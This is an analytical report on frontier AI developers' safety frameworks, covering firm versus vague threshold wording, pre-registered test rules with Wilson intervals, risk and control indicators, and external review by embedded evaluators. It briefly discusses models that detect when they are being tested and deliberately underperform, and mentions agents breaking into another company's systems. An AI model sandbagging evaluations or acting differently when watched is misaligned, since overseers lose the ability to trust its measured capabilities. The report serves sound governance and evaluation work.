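> Before anyone outside the testing team uses a new model, the chief safety officer will record whether it gives novices meaningful help in making or releasing a listed agent. If it does, the company will not let anyone outside the testing team use the model until the safeguards in Annex A are in operation. A novice is a person with a basic technical background in biology. A listed agent is any pathogen or toxin on the US Select Agents list on the day of the test. Help is meaningful only if the novice could not have got it from the tools available in 2021.

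The redraft has a named officer, a deadline, a type of user, a baseline and a list that the developer doesn't control. The definition of a novice and the 2021 baseline come from OpenAI's framework, and xAI used the Select Agents list in 2025. Putting the redraft into practice would still require deciding how testers measure the help.

Now suppose the company trains a model that is useless to novices, who can't carry out its instructions in the lab. The same model would let a trained virologist recreate a listed virus in a few weeks instead of a year. The chief safety officer would truthfully record that the model does not help novices, and the company could release it without any of the safeguards in Annex A. The weak clause, though less precise, would arguably have covered this model, because the model "may significantly assist" weapons development.

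OpenAI's real tiers have a similar gap. A model reaches Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons if it helps novices create known threats, and Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process without human help. A model that helps experts with known threats seems to fall into Tier 1, the lowest, which includes any model that "lowers barriers to experts". This is defensible, since novices far outnumber experts and an expert may not need much help. But the description of Tier 1 doesn't limit how much a model can lower those barriers. SB 53 handles this situation better because its test is whether the model gave expert-level help, regardless of who received it.

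A drafter could close the gap with another sentence:

> The same duty applies if the model enables a person with professional training in the field to make or release a listed agent in less than half the time needed with the tools available in 2021.

The figure of one half is invented, and a real drafter would need evidence for it. The sentence would also hinder legitimate research, because a good AI research assistant speeds up experts by design, and vaccine developers work with some of the same pathogens as attackers. For experts, Annex A could perhaps require the company to check who its users are and where they work, which would burden legitimate laboratories less than blocking the subject for everyone.

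### Whether precise words miss their purpose

The virologist's model illustrates a general objection to precise drafting. Drafters often replace what they care about with a proxy that is easier to check. "Novice" stands for the people most likely to misuse a model, the Select Agents list for the deadliest organisms, and 50 deaths for catastrophe. Each proxy can fail to match what it stands for, most obviously when someone engineers a pathogen that is on no list.

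The legal rules that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows set thresholds for computation, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. xAI warns in its framework that copying a model's reasoning traces can reproduce advanced capabilities "while expending far fewer computational resources". A model made this way could therefore be dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

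Precise rules can also lead companies to follow their wording but not their purpose. A company that knows exactly what a rule covers can train a model to do badly on listed agents while leaving its general laboratory skills intact. Staff may ask only whether a model meets the definition, not whether it is dangerous. A company that wants to behave well may think more carefully under a vague duty to use "appropriate" safeguards than under a checklist.

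This is a good argument against relying on definitions alone, but a weak defence of the existing texts. If open wording protected the public against new dangers, the published frameworks should contain strong commitments to look for them. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. xAI's current framework uses typical wording when it says the company "may identify and assess other risks", which allows the company to look for new risks but does not require it to.

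One reply to the objection is to combine a precise minimum with a general duty above it:

> The thresholds in this section are a minimum. The company will also apply safeguards to any other ability that it has reasonable grounds to believe could cause comparable harm. Nothing in this paragraph permits the company to do less than the thresholds require.

The general duty would cover the virologist's model even if nobody had thought of experts when drafting the thresholds. It would be hard to enforce, because people could dispute the meaning of "comparable harm" just as they could "materially contribute". But if enforcement fails, the public still has the minimum. The last sentence permits using judgment to add safeguards, but never to remove them. xAI's framework of December 2025 had part of this structure. It covered risks that included, but were "not limited to", those in California's definition,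 though it had no firm duty to act on the additional ones.

Another option is a rule that requires caution when a company is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Several developers took this approach voluntarily in 2025. OpenAI presents its own precautions as an example of a safety margin but does not promise to repeat them. A drafter could make this a duty by writing that the company "will treat a threshold as reached unless its tests rule this out".

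Under "if we determine", a developer with inconclusive tests can release its model without extra safeguards. Under the doubt rule it has to add them, so a developer that wants to avoid the expense has a reason to run better tests. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and fewer tests can do so as models improve. The rule may end up covering nearly every new model, including harmless ones that biologists would like to use. A drafter could limit this by stating in advance what kind of study would end the presumption.

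The doubt rule would not have applied to the virologist's model, because nobody doubted that the model was useless to novices. Only the general duty or the extra sentence about experts would have helped. A framework probably needs both the doubt rule, for uncertain evidence, and the general duty, for definitions that turn out to be wrong, with the precise minimum as a baseline.

### Adoption by developer

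All eight developers use some firm wording, but they use it for different things. OpenAI's wording is firmest in its definitions. Amazon, Microsoft and G42 are more definite about who reports to whom, or how often, than about what counts as dangerous.

The table gives examples of firm and discretionary wording. The examples for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 come mainly from the texts that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions, so their rows show the wording of earlier frameworks, not the current ones.

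| Developer | Text and date | Firm or defined wording | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 (replaced in February 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will make the ultimate determination" | Reviews deployed systems "on a reasonable cadence" |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026; Preparedness Framework version 2, 15 April 2025 | A floor of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion; a definition of "novice"; fixed baselines of 2021 and 2024 | "Materially contribute"; "sufficiently minimize"; "may solicit" outside advice |
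| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 (replaced on 17 April 2026) | Defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to cause severe harm | "Historical rates"; "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Text scored in the 2025 study | "Will update" the framework in light of how deployed models behave | Threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
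| xAI | 30 June 2026 | "Will" carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year | "May" shut a system down; no figure for severe harm; risk tiers that it doesn't set out |
| Microsoft | Text scored in the 2025 study | Retests models at least every six months; designates senior executives as owners of risks | Does not clearly define the duties of its Chief Responsible AI Officer |
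| Amazon | Text scored in the 2025 study | Testers "will report" results above a threshold to named senior posts | "Severe risks" |
| G42 | Text scored in the 2025 study | Internal test reports at least every six months, to a board whose members it lists by post | Seeks outside advice "as deemed appropriate" |

Google DeepMind's current framework may be firmer than its row suggests. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a glossary and a governance section, and it merges the thresholds for AI research with those for misaligned models. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers it an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin" and the framework still dependent on internal judgment.

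## Fixing in advance which test results count

The stricter clause on biological weapons requires a chief safety officer to record whether a new model gives novices meaningful help, but it leaves open how the officer should find out. Suppose the model answers just under half of a set of laboratory questions correctly. The officer could record that it helps novices, because it often gives good advice, or that it doesn't, because it is wrong more often than right. Either entry would comply with the clause, and the officer would be choosing between them with a release date in mind.

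Pre-registration takes away most of a developer's freedom to decide after testing which results count. The developer writes down the tests, the relevant scores and the decision rule, and dates the record before anyone tests the model. The developer can still dispute an unwelcome result, but can't claim to have planned a different interpretation all along.

### What goes into the record

The record has to start with a threat specific enough to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of a small group trying to make one of the most strictly controlled pathogens. Its members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 between them. OpenAI's High threshold also concerns novices, but AI Lab Watch points out that it doesn't specify whether the model has to enable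 0.01% of them or all of them.

The developer then chooses the tests and states what each one can show. An easy test is useful for ruling an ability out. A model that fails multiple-choice questions about laboratory work probably can't guide anyone through the work itself, but passing them doesn't show that it can. The developer should also fix the number of tasks and the grading method in the record. Testers need to improve their prompts on a separate set of tasks, because tuning and scoring on the same ones can make a model look more capable than it is.

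Test results depend on how hard the testers try as well as on what they ask. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which the same model scores 47.3% with standard methods, 52.6% with extra supporting software, and 63.7% when testers also give it more resources and keep the best of five answers. If the threshold is 60%, only the last score exceeds it. A developer that hasn't fixed the level of effort beforehand can therefore stay below the threshold by trying less hard. The record should state the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the staff hours and whether the safeguards are switched off.

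The next step is to set the score that triggers action, with a safety margin. Testers rarely find the best way to use a model in the time they have, so a test result shows the minimum the model can do, and users may get more out of it after release. AI Lab Watch recommends a margin based on a cautious estimate of what better methods would add to the score. If they could add 16 points, as in the invented results, a developer that worries about a score of 60% should act at 44%.

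The record also needs a rule for unclear results and a date that the developer can't alter. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol for planning AI evaluations, suggests depositing the plan in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately.

### Twenty-four tasks out of fifty

The rule for unclear results is easy to overlook, and it can decide the outcome. Take a line of 60% and a test with 50 laboratory tasks. The model solves 24 of them, a score of 48%. The 50 tasks stand for a much larger number of problems that a novice could run into, and a different 50 might have produced a different score. A Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion measured on a small sample, shows how different. If p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

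(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 24 tasks out of 50, this gives a range of 34.8% to 61.5%.

Under a rule based on the score, the model has not reached the line, because 48% is less than 60%, and the developer can release it without the extra safeguards. Under a rule based on the upper bound, the safeguards become compulsory, because 61.5% is more than 60% and the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the line. If the text sets the line but doesn't specify which rule applies, the developer can choose one after seeing the result. The two rules give different results whenever the model solves between 24 and 29 tasks.

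A rule that uses the upper bound also needs to specify a confidence level. At 90% confidence instead of 95%, the interval for the same 24 tasks ends at 59.4%, and the model no longer crosses the threshold.

The score rule gives developers no reason to pay for a larger test, but the upper-bound rule does, because a larger test narrows the interval. If the model had solved 96 tasks out of 200, which is also 48%, the 95% interval would have ended at 54.9% and the developer could have released it without the extra safeguards.

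The interval accounts only for chance differences in which tasks were selected. It doesn't account for poor prompting or for tasks that barely resemble real laboratory work, so the developer still needs the safety margin and a good choice of tests. The missing part of the clause on biological weapons could read as follows, with invented figures:

> Before the final training run begins, the company will deposit a dated copy of this rule with an outside body. The test consists of 50 laboratory tasks, drawn at random from a pool the training team has not seen, with one scored attempt at each. Testers will switch off refusals, allow web search and spend 200 hours improving their prompts on separate tasks. The threshold is 60% of tasks solved, 10 points below the score the company considers dangerous. The company will treat the threshold as reached unless the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval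 is below 60%.

### Pairing a measured risk with a measured protection

A precise threshold achieves little if crossing it only requires the developer to adopt "appropriate" safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes setting thresholds in pairs. The first is for a key risk indicator, usually a measure of what the model can do, such as a test score. The second is for a key control indicator, which measures protection, for example by the number of successful attempts to bypass the safeguards each month. When a model reaches the first threshold, the developer must meet the second, or pause development if it can't.

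Each pair depends on a risk tolerance, meaning how much harm is acceptable and with what probability. Setting any two of the three quantities determines the third. Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rule for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain level 3 on a published security scale to keep the risk of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. To lower the 1%, the developer would have to act at a lower score or protect the model better.

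To find such numbers, a developer would break an attack into steps and have experts estimate how much a model could help with each one. For example, experts could identify the tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test, so that its scores would relate to real-world risk.

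AI has nothing like aviation's accident records, which help regulators enforce a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues concede that it remains hard to link test scores to damage. A figure such as 1% a year would for now be an informed guess. Pairing a trigger with a response would still be useful, because an outsider could see both and dispute the guess. Stelling and colleagues based SaferAI's scoring largely on this approach.

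Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Safeguards such as strong security take a long time to build, and a developer that sets its thresholds months before a launch faces less commercial pressure to set them too high.

### A proposal that exists in parts

None of these researchers has drafted a complete pre-registration clause for a safety framework, but together they cover nearly everything such a clause would need.

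The UK government's AI Security Institute already pre-registers some of its model testing. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. The registration covers the threat, the tasks, the scoring and the general approach to drawing out abilities, but not the final prompts, which testers can tune only once they have the model. The institute pre-registers mainly to maintain quality when time is short. It hopes eventually to define in advance which results would count as above a threshold.

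McCaslin and colleagues focus on disclosure. For full credit under their standard, a model report must state which score ranges would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the testers set those ranges before or after running the test. A company that set them afterwards and disclosed this could still get full credit. Their sample text goes further: its fictional developer has registered a 60% threshold with an outside party.

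Carro and colleagues provide the most detailed procedure, in which evaluators register their goals, design and plan before collecting any data and explain every deviation in the final report. They note that earlier proposals, including the institute's and STREAM, contain few details on how to pre-register. But their protocol covers AI evaluations of every kind, including tests of delivery robots and customer-service bots, and it doesn't tie results to safeguards. Campos and colleagues tie results to safeguards but don't require a sealed record. A drafter could combine Carro and colleagues' procedure with the consequences that Campos and colleagues attach to results.

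### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI already sets "pre-determined" warning levels for its automated tests, though the final decision is a "holistic judgment". According to its Frontier Governance Framework, some of the tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but none can establish that it has. The framework contains no scores, so an outsider can't check whether a model exceeded a warning level or whether OpenAI changed that level from one model to the next.

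This process led OpenAI to conclude cautiously in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI announced the finding after a few days of tests and consultation with experts, but the announcement included no scores and no threshold set in advance. Readers could not tell whether a rule had required the finding or staff had judged it wise. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

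The case is some evidence that a developer with discretion won't always use it to play down a risk. But it is only one case, and it came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when a lenient finding would have been hard to defend. If OpenAI had registered a rule, it could have announced how many well-defended systems Astra had broken into, how many it took to count as Critical, and which further test would settle the question. The further test would have mattered most, because without a registered test or deadline, a developer can put off the duty to halt by remaining unsure for as long as it likes.

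In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's old and new thresholds for AI research. Under the old policy, a model reached the first threshold when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic, and the second when it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, has a single threshold, which a model reaches when it can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic had previously used this measure for the higher of the two old thresholds, so in effect it dropped the lower one. At that lower threshold, it had promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" of this kind at the new threshold, but it doesn't commit to making one if others don't.

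Unlike Google DeepMind's "historical rates", the new threshold has a number and a fixed baseline, but it still isn't tied to specific test results. Nobody can observe a year's worth of AI progress until the year is over, so Anthropic would have to forecast what a model could do. The old lower threshold was arguably easier to test, because a company can give a model the tasks it would give a new employee and see how well it does them.

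Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy created a perverse incentive. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. A registered rule would weaken this incentive, because the test score would determine whether the model had reached the threshold. It would also make the safeguards or pause harder to avoid, and a developer might respond by rewriting the threshold before the next test. The dated record wouldn't prevent that, but it would show which rule the developer had abandoned and when.

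### Tests that wear out, leak or break

Once models have improved so much that every new one scores 95% on a test, the test can no longer show that a model is below the line. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer must then treat each of those models as having reached the line, which is cautious. The risk is that the developer drops the test after seeing a high score and switches to a harder one on which the same model scores 30%. To prevent this, the developer could register a replacement test together with the original and switch to it for the next model once any model has scored above 90%. It could also run both tests on an older model to check that the new line is about as strict as the old one.

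Someone still has to build the harder tests in time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, supports dividing the effort between tests for more severe abilities and tests close to what the best models can currently do. This lets testers track steady progress and limits how late they notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

Models that recognise when they are being tested are harder to deal with. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model could then score 48% because it is holding back. Pre-registration can't solve this, and a fixed line could make matters worse if people trusted the score more because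 the procedure looked rigorous. A developer could also register that a low score doesn't count if the model's reasoning or behaviour suggests it knew it was being tested, but this only helps if testers can detect the signs.

Developers could also train a model to fail the registered tasks, just as they could train it around a precise definition. Publishing the tasks would make this easier, and the tasks might end up in training data by accident. An outside body could instead hold a large pool of tasks and draw 50 at random for each model. Its staff would need to run them without the developer recording the questions, and the AI Security Institute already mentions such guarantees as a way to protect its tests. The developer would have to give an outsider early access to its model and accept a result it could not fully inspect.

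Some tests turn out to be faulty. Suppose that after the model has attempted the 50 laboratory tasks, a reviewer finds errors in the answer keys for six tasks it was marked as failing. Without those six, its score rises from 48% (24 out of 50) to 55% (24 out of 44). A rule that banned every change would preserve the error. Carro and colleagues allow changes as long as evaluators document and explain them. For a safety framework, a drafter could add that the developer must publish both scores and act on the more worrying one, unless an outside reviewer agrees otherwise. This would let the developer correct mistakes while preventing it from using corrections to get a model cleared.

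### Keeping dangerous details secret

An attacker might learn from a full public registration which steps in making a weapon are hardest and which questions a model answers well. Developers therefore have a good reason to withhold some details, but they could easily use it as an excuse to withhold more than they need to.

McCaslin and colleagues would let a company omit sensitive details from its report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party. The same arrangement would work for a registration. The developer could publish the line, the rule for unclear results and a general description of the threat, and give the tasks to the third party under seal. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

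Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Material is public by default. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel examines the material and can decide that the authors were too secretive. If the panel can't see the material either, the authors may still mention their result, but they can't use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. A safety framework could adopt this last rule by requiring a developer that shows its tests to nobody to treat the threshold as reached. That would probably be too strict for tests that rely on classified information, unless a government body could review them.

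Secrecy limits what outsiders can check even when a developer cooperates. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published evaluations, but key sections of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results. A sealed deposit would give one outside body enough information to check the line, though everyone else would have to trust that body.

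### Whether a precise line implies too much confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object to the thresholds themselves. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. They argue that developers treat a model's measured abilities as its actual abilities. They add qualifiers to developers' own sentences, for example inserting "{we believe}" into Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 Standard, its basic set of safeguards, is appropriate. A capable model might hide an ability, or testers might miss it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, and none accounted adequately for such false negatives. They also considered OpenAI's 2023 framework lopsided, because it allowed the company to investigate and overrule an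 alarming result but provided no way to detect a falsely reassuring one.

A line of 60% could add to this false confidence, because 59% would look safe. Collman and colleagues want developers to respond by publishing more numbers, not by making thresholds vaguer. These numbers would include how likely their tests are to err in each direction and which balance of errors they accept. A registered rule makes part of this calculation possible. Suppose that a model could solve exactly 60% of all tasks of the kind in the test, which puts it on the line. In a test with 50 tasks, it would solve fewer than 30 by chance about 44% of the time, and under the score rule the developer would then release it as safe. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer would wrongly clear it only about 3% of the time.

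The upper-bound rule causes more false alarms than the score rule. A model that could solve only 40% of such tasks would almost never reach the threshold under the score rule, but under the upper-bound rule the developer would be unable to clear it about 16% of the time. Someone has to decide whether missing fewer dangerous models is worth delaying some harmless ones. With a registered rule, the developer makes that decision openly, before it knows which model will be affected.

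These percentages cover only sampling error. Collman and colleagues worry more about abilities that nobody thought to test and models that deliberately underperform, and no calculation on 50 tasks can estimate those risks. The risks are a strong reason not to treat a result below the line as proof of safety, and a general duty to act on dangers that the thresholds don't cover would still be necessary. They are a weaker reason not to fix the line in advance, because a developer that chooses its line afterwards would miss the same dangers and could more easily ignore the ones it finds.

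### What registration has done in medicine

Drug companies face similar temptations. In what is called outcome switching, a company might test whether a drug prevents heart attacks, find that it doesn't, and report an improvement in blood pressure as though that had been the aim. Carro and colleagues write that such incentives led companies to hide or play down side effects and evidence that drugs didn't work. Most jurisdictions now require companies to register their methods and analysis plans, and get a regulator's approval, before a trial begins.

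According to Carro and colleagues, registration and similar rules tend to reduce false positives (findings that a treatment works when it doesn't). This supports pre-registration, but it doesn't show that registration stops outcome switching. A researcher can still register one outcome and report another, and the switch comes to light only if a reviewer or reader compares the registration with the published results. An AI safety framework should therefore name the person who will make this comparison and require them to publish what they find, since registration would do little if nobody checked it.

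The analogy with drug trials is also weaker than it looks, because the incentives are opposite. A drug company hopes to find an effect, while an AI developer that tests for dangerous abilities hopes to find nothing. The developer can easily find nothing by using few tasks, prompting the model badly or stopping early. Much of the benefit in medicine comes from fixing in advance which outcome counts. For AI, it is probably most important to fix the number of tasks, the effort and the rule for unclear results, since these prevent a weak test from passing as a reassuring result. Medical regulators can also refuse to approve a drug if the trial was poor, but a safety framework has no such regulator unless the developer or a law provides one.

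### Adoption by developer

None of the eight developers appears to publish both a dated cutoff score and a rule for unclear results. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that developers almost never explain in public why they chose the thresholds they use when outside experts test whether a model can help with weapons.

The evidence for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 is mostly indirect. They scored low on risk analysis in SaferAI's study, so their 2025 texts probably did not contain a full decision rule. The Google DeepMind entry describes an older version of the company's framework, which Collman and colleagues quote.

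| Developer | Text and date | What it fixes in advance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.0, 24 February 2026 (followed by an April 2026 text) | A threshold for AI research, at twice the 2018–2024 pace of progress | How to measure progress and forecast a model's effect on it |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026; Preparedness Framework version 2, 15 April 2025 | Test scores that signal a possible threshold | The scores are not in either text, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" |
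| Google DeepMind | Version 2.0, February 2025 (version 3.1 has been in force since 17 April 2026) | An "alert threshold" for early-warning tests | How to allow for tests that miss an ability |
| Meta | Text scored in the 2025 study | Thresholds that prompt particular measures | What evidence shows that a model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | A full risk assessment at least once a year | Which results are acceptable |
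| Microsoft | Text scored in the 2025 study | Retests at least every six months | Probably the full decision rule |
| Amazon | Text scored in the 2025 study | Who receives a result above a threshold | Probably the full decision rule |
| G42 | Text scored in the 2025 study | Internal test reports at least every six months | Probably the full decision rule |

xAI has moved furthest away from pre-registration, because it dropped the two pass marks that anyone could have compared with its results.

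## External sign-off on exceptions

A registered test can settle whether a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model anyway. The invented clause on biological weapons included the sentence "Leadership may approve exceptions", so a chief executive could approve one the day after the test. The usual remedy is external sign-off, a requirement that someone outside the developer approve a decision before it takes effect. Companies and politicians announced a lot of outside oversight in 2026, but almost none of it includes this requirement.

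### Four powers that people call oversight

An outside party can stop the company from acting only if it has a veto. An adviser gives an opinion, which the company may ignore. Someone who attests to a procedure confirms that the company took the required steps, for example that the board received the test report before the release, but does not judge the decision itself. An auditor reviews a past period and reports where the company broke its rules.

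A chief executive might want to let one large customer use a model without the required filter, even though the model has reached the threshold for helping novices. An adviser could call the plan reckless, but the chief executive could still go ahead. An attestation would only confirm that the chief executive had signed the right form. A later audit would probably find no breach, since the framework lets leadership approve exceptions. An external reviewer with a veto could block the exception and keep the filter on.

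The three weaker powers can still change what a company does, because the company may drop a plan that it expects a respected reviewer to criticise publicly. This works only if the reviewer learns of the plan in time and is free to publish.

It also matters whether the reviewer is part of the company. A board, or a trust that appoints directors, can hold a real veto and usually knows more about the company than an outside reviewer does. But directors answer for the company's commercial success and rely on management for most of their information. An outside reviewer starts without these ties but can come to depend on the company for fees and access.

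### Vetoes inside the company, reviews outside it

Anthropic's policy gives insiders a veto over the kind of exception that a marginal-risk clause allows. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report (the company's regular assessment of its models' dangers) if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. The trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. But the report doesn't need this approval if staff conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, so the people who write it have some control over whether the veto applies.

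Anthropic's framework gives outsiders less power. Each year a third party checks whether Anthropic has complied with its main procedural commitments, which is close to pure attestation. If Anthropic has "significantly redacted" a Risk Report and the model is "highly capable", a third party also reviews whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace a large, elite research team, or dramatically speed up its work, in a field where rapid advances could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar and object that Anthropic's conditions for independent review are too narrow. Anthropic itself decides whether it has redacted a report significantly.

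Anthropic has since authorised the trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes for version 3.2, from 29 April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, has separate rules for selecting reviewers, their timing and access, and what a review contains.

METR has already reviewed several of these reports and has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated AI research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought, for example, that a survey on how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed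 that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this view almost four months after 15 July, so even with a veto it could not have held anything back.

G42 promises a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. The auditor reports on what the company has already done and can't stop a release.

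OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions. This is a weaker check than Anthropic's rule for marginal risk, which requires board approval before a decision takes effect, because a decision at OpenAI stands until the directors hear about it, meet and intervene. OpenAI could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but reversing a decision achieves nothing once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download.

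### The case for compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent party regularly check whether a company follows its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer also asks whether the framework is good enough.

The authors expect companies to comply more closely if someone is going to check. Studies in other industries have found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. A review would also reassure the board, the public and competitors. Reassuring competitors matters for marginal-risk clauses, because a company that wants to lower its safeguards to match a rival's has to know what the rival's safeguards are. Most of this evidence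 comes from ordinary corporate auditing, though, and nobody has yet shown that it carries over to AI companies. METR, which might conduct such reviews, employs at least one of the authors.

A company would have to choose who reviews it, what the reviewers may see, how they measure compliance, what becomes public, what happens after a bad result, and how often to repeat the review. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling confidential information, but low on AI expertise. Evaluation organisations such as METR know AI well but had no experience of compliance reviews as of 2025. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing the two kinds of organisation.

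To measure compliance, the company can turn each vague promise into controls that a reviewer can mark as met or unmet. For example, the controls for a promise to keep the safety case accurate after release could include naming two staff members to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer would test a random selection. This makes a framework easier to check, but the company may have to pay a professional firm to write the controls, and the controls can become too rigid as risks change.

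The least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe provides very little check on the company. An accounting firm looks at public statements, organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the promises as written. The company announces that a review took place and doesn't have to delay any action. In the most demanding version, accountants and subject experts also interview staff, examine system logs and test the systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

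That delay is the closest the proposal comes to a veto, but it wouldn't stop a bad exception, because the reviewer only checks whether the company followed its framework. A framework that says "Leadership may approve exceptions" allows any exception leadership approves. Reviewers can help only if the framework sets conditions for exceptions. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause sets some, and an outsider could check whether the company had met them. Even then, a yearly review could come months after OpenAI had lowered its safeguards.

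### Evaluators with desks at the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Embedded evaluators work on the premises with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe models during training, follow decisions, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They can report what they find, but Anthropic has not announced that they can stop a release.

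Anthropic named its first partner, Accenture's AI business Faculty, on 18 September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

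The right to publish has been harder to settle. In SaferAI's study of the 2025 frameworks, no company had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, although Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

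SaferAI's finding no longer holds for everything Anthropic does. Under the October terms, as Reuters describes them, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. But these terms apply only to METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier still need the company's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report.

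A right to publish conclusions also doesn't guarantee that readers can check them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists but have to take METR's word for what it implies.

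OpenAI's terms have been more restrictive. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The researchers expect more openness in future. OpenAI now says its standard practice is to let evaluators disclose major redactions, but in October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

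That month OpenAI also dismissed three employees over how they had accessed and handled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Homewood and colleagues had warned that such fear could lead staff to censor themselves. Even evaluators who can enter the building won't learn much if employees avoid them.

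### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

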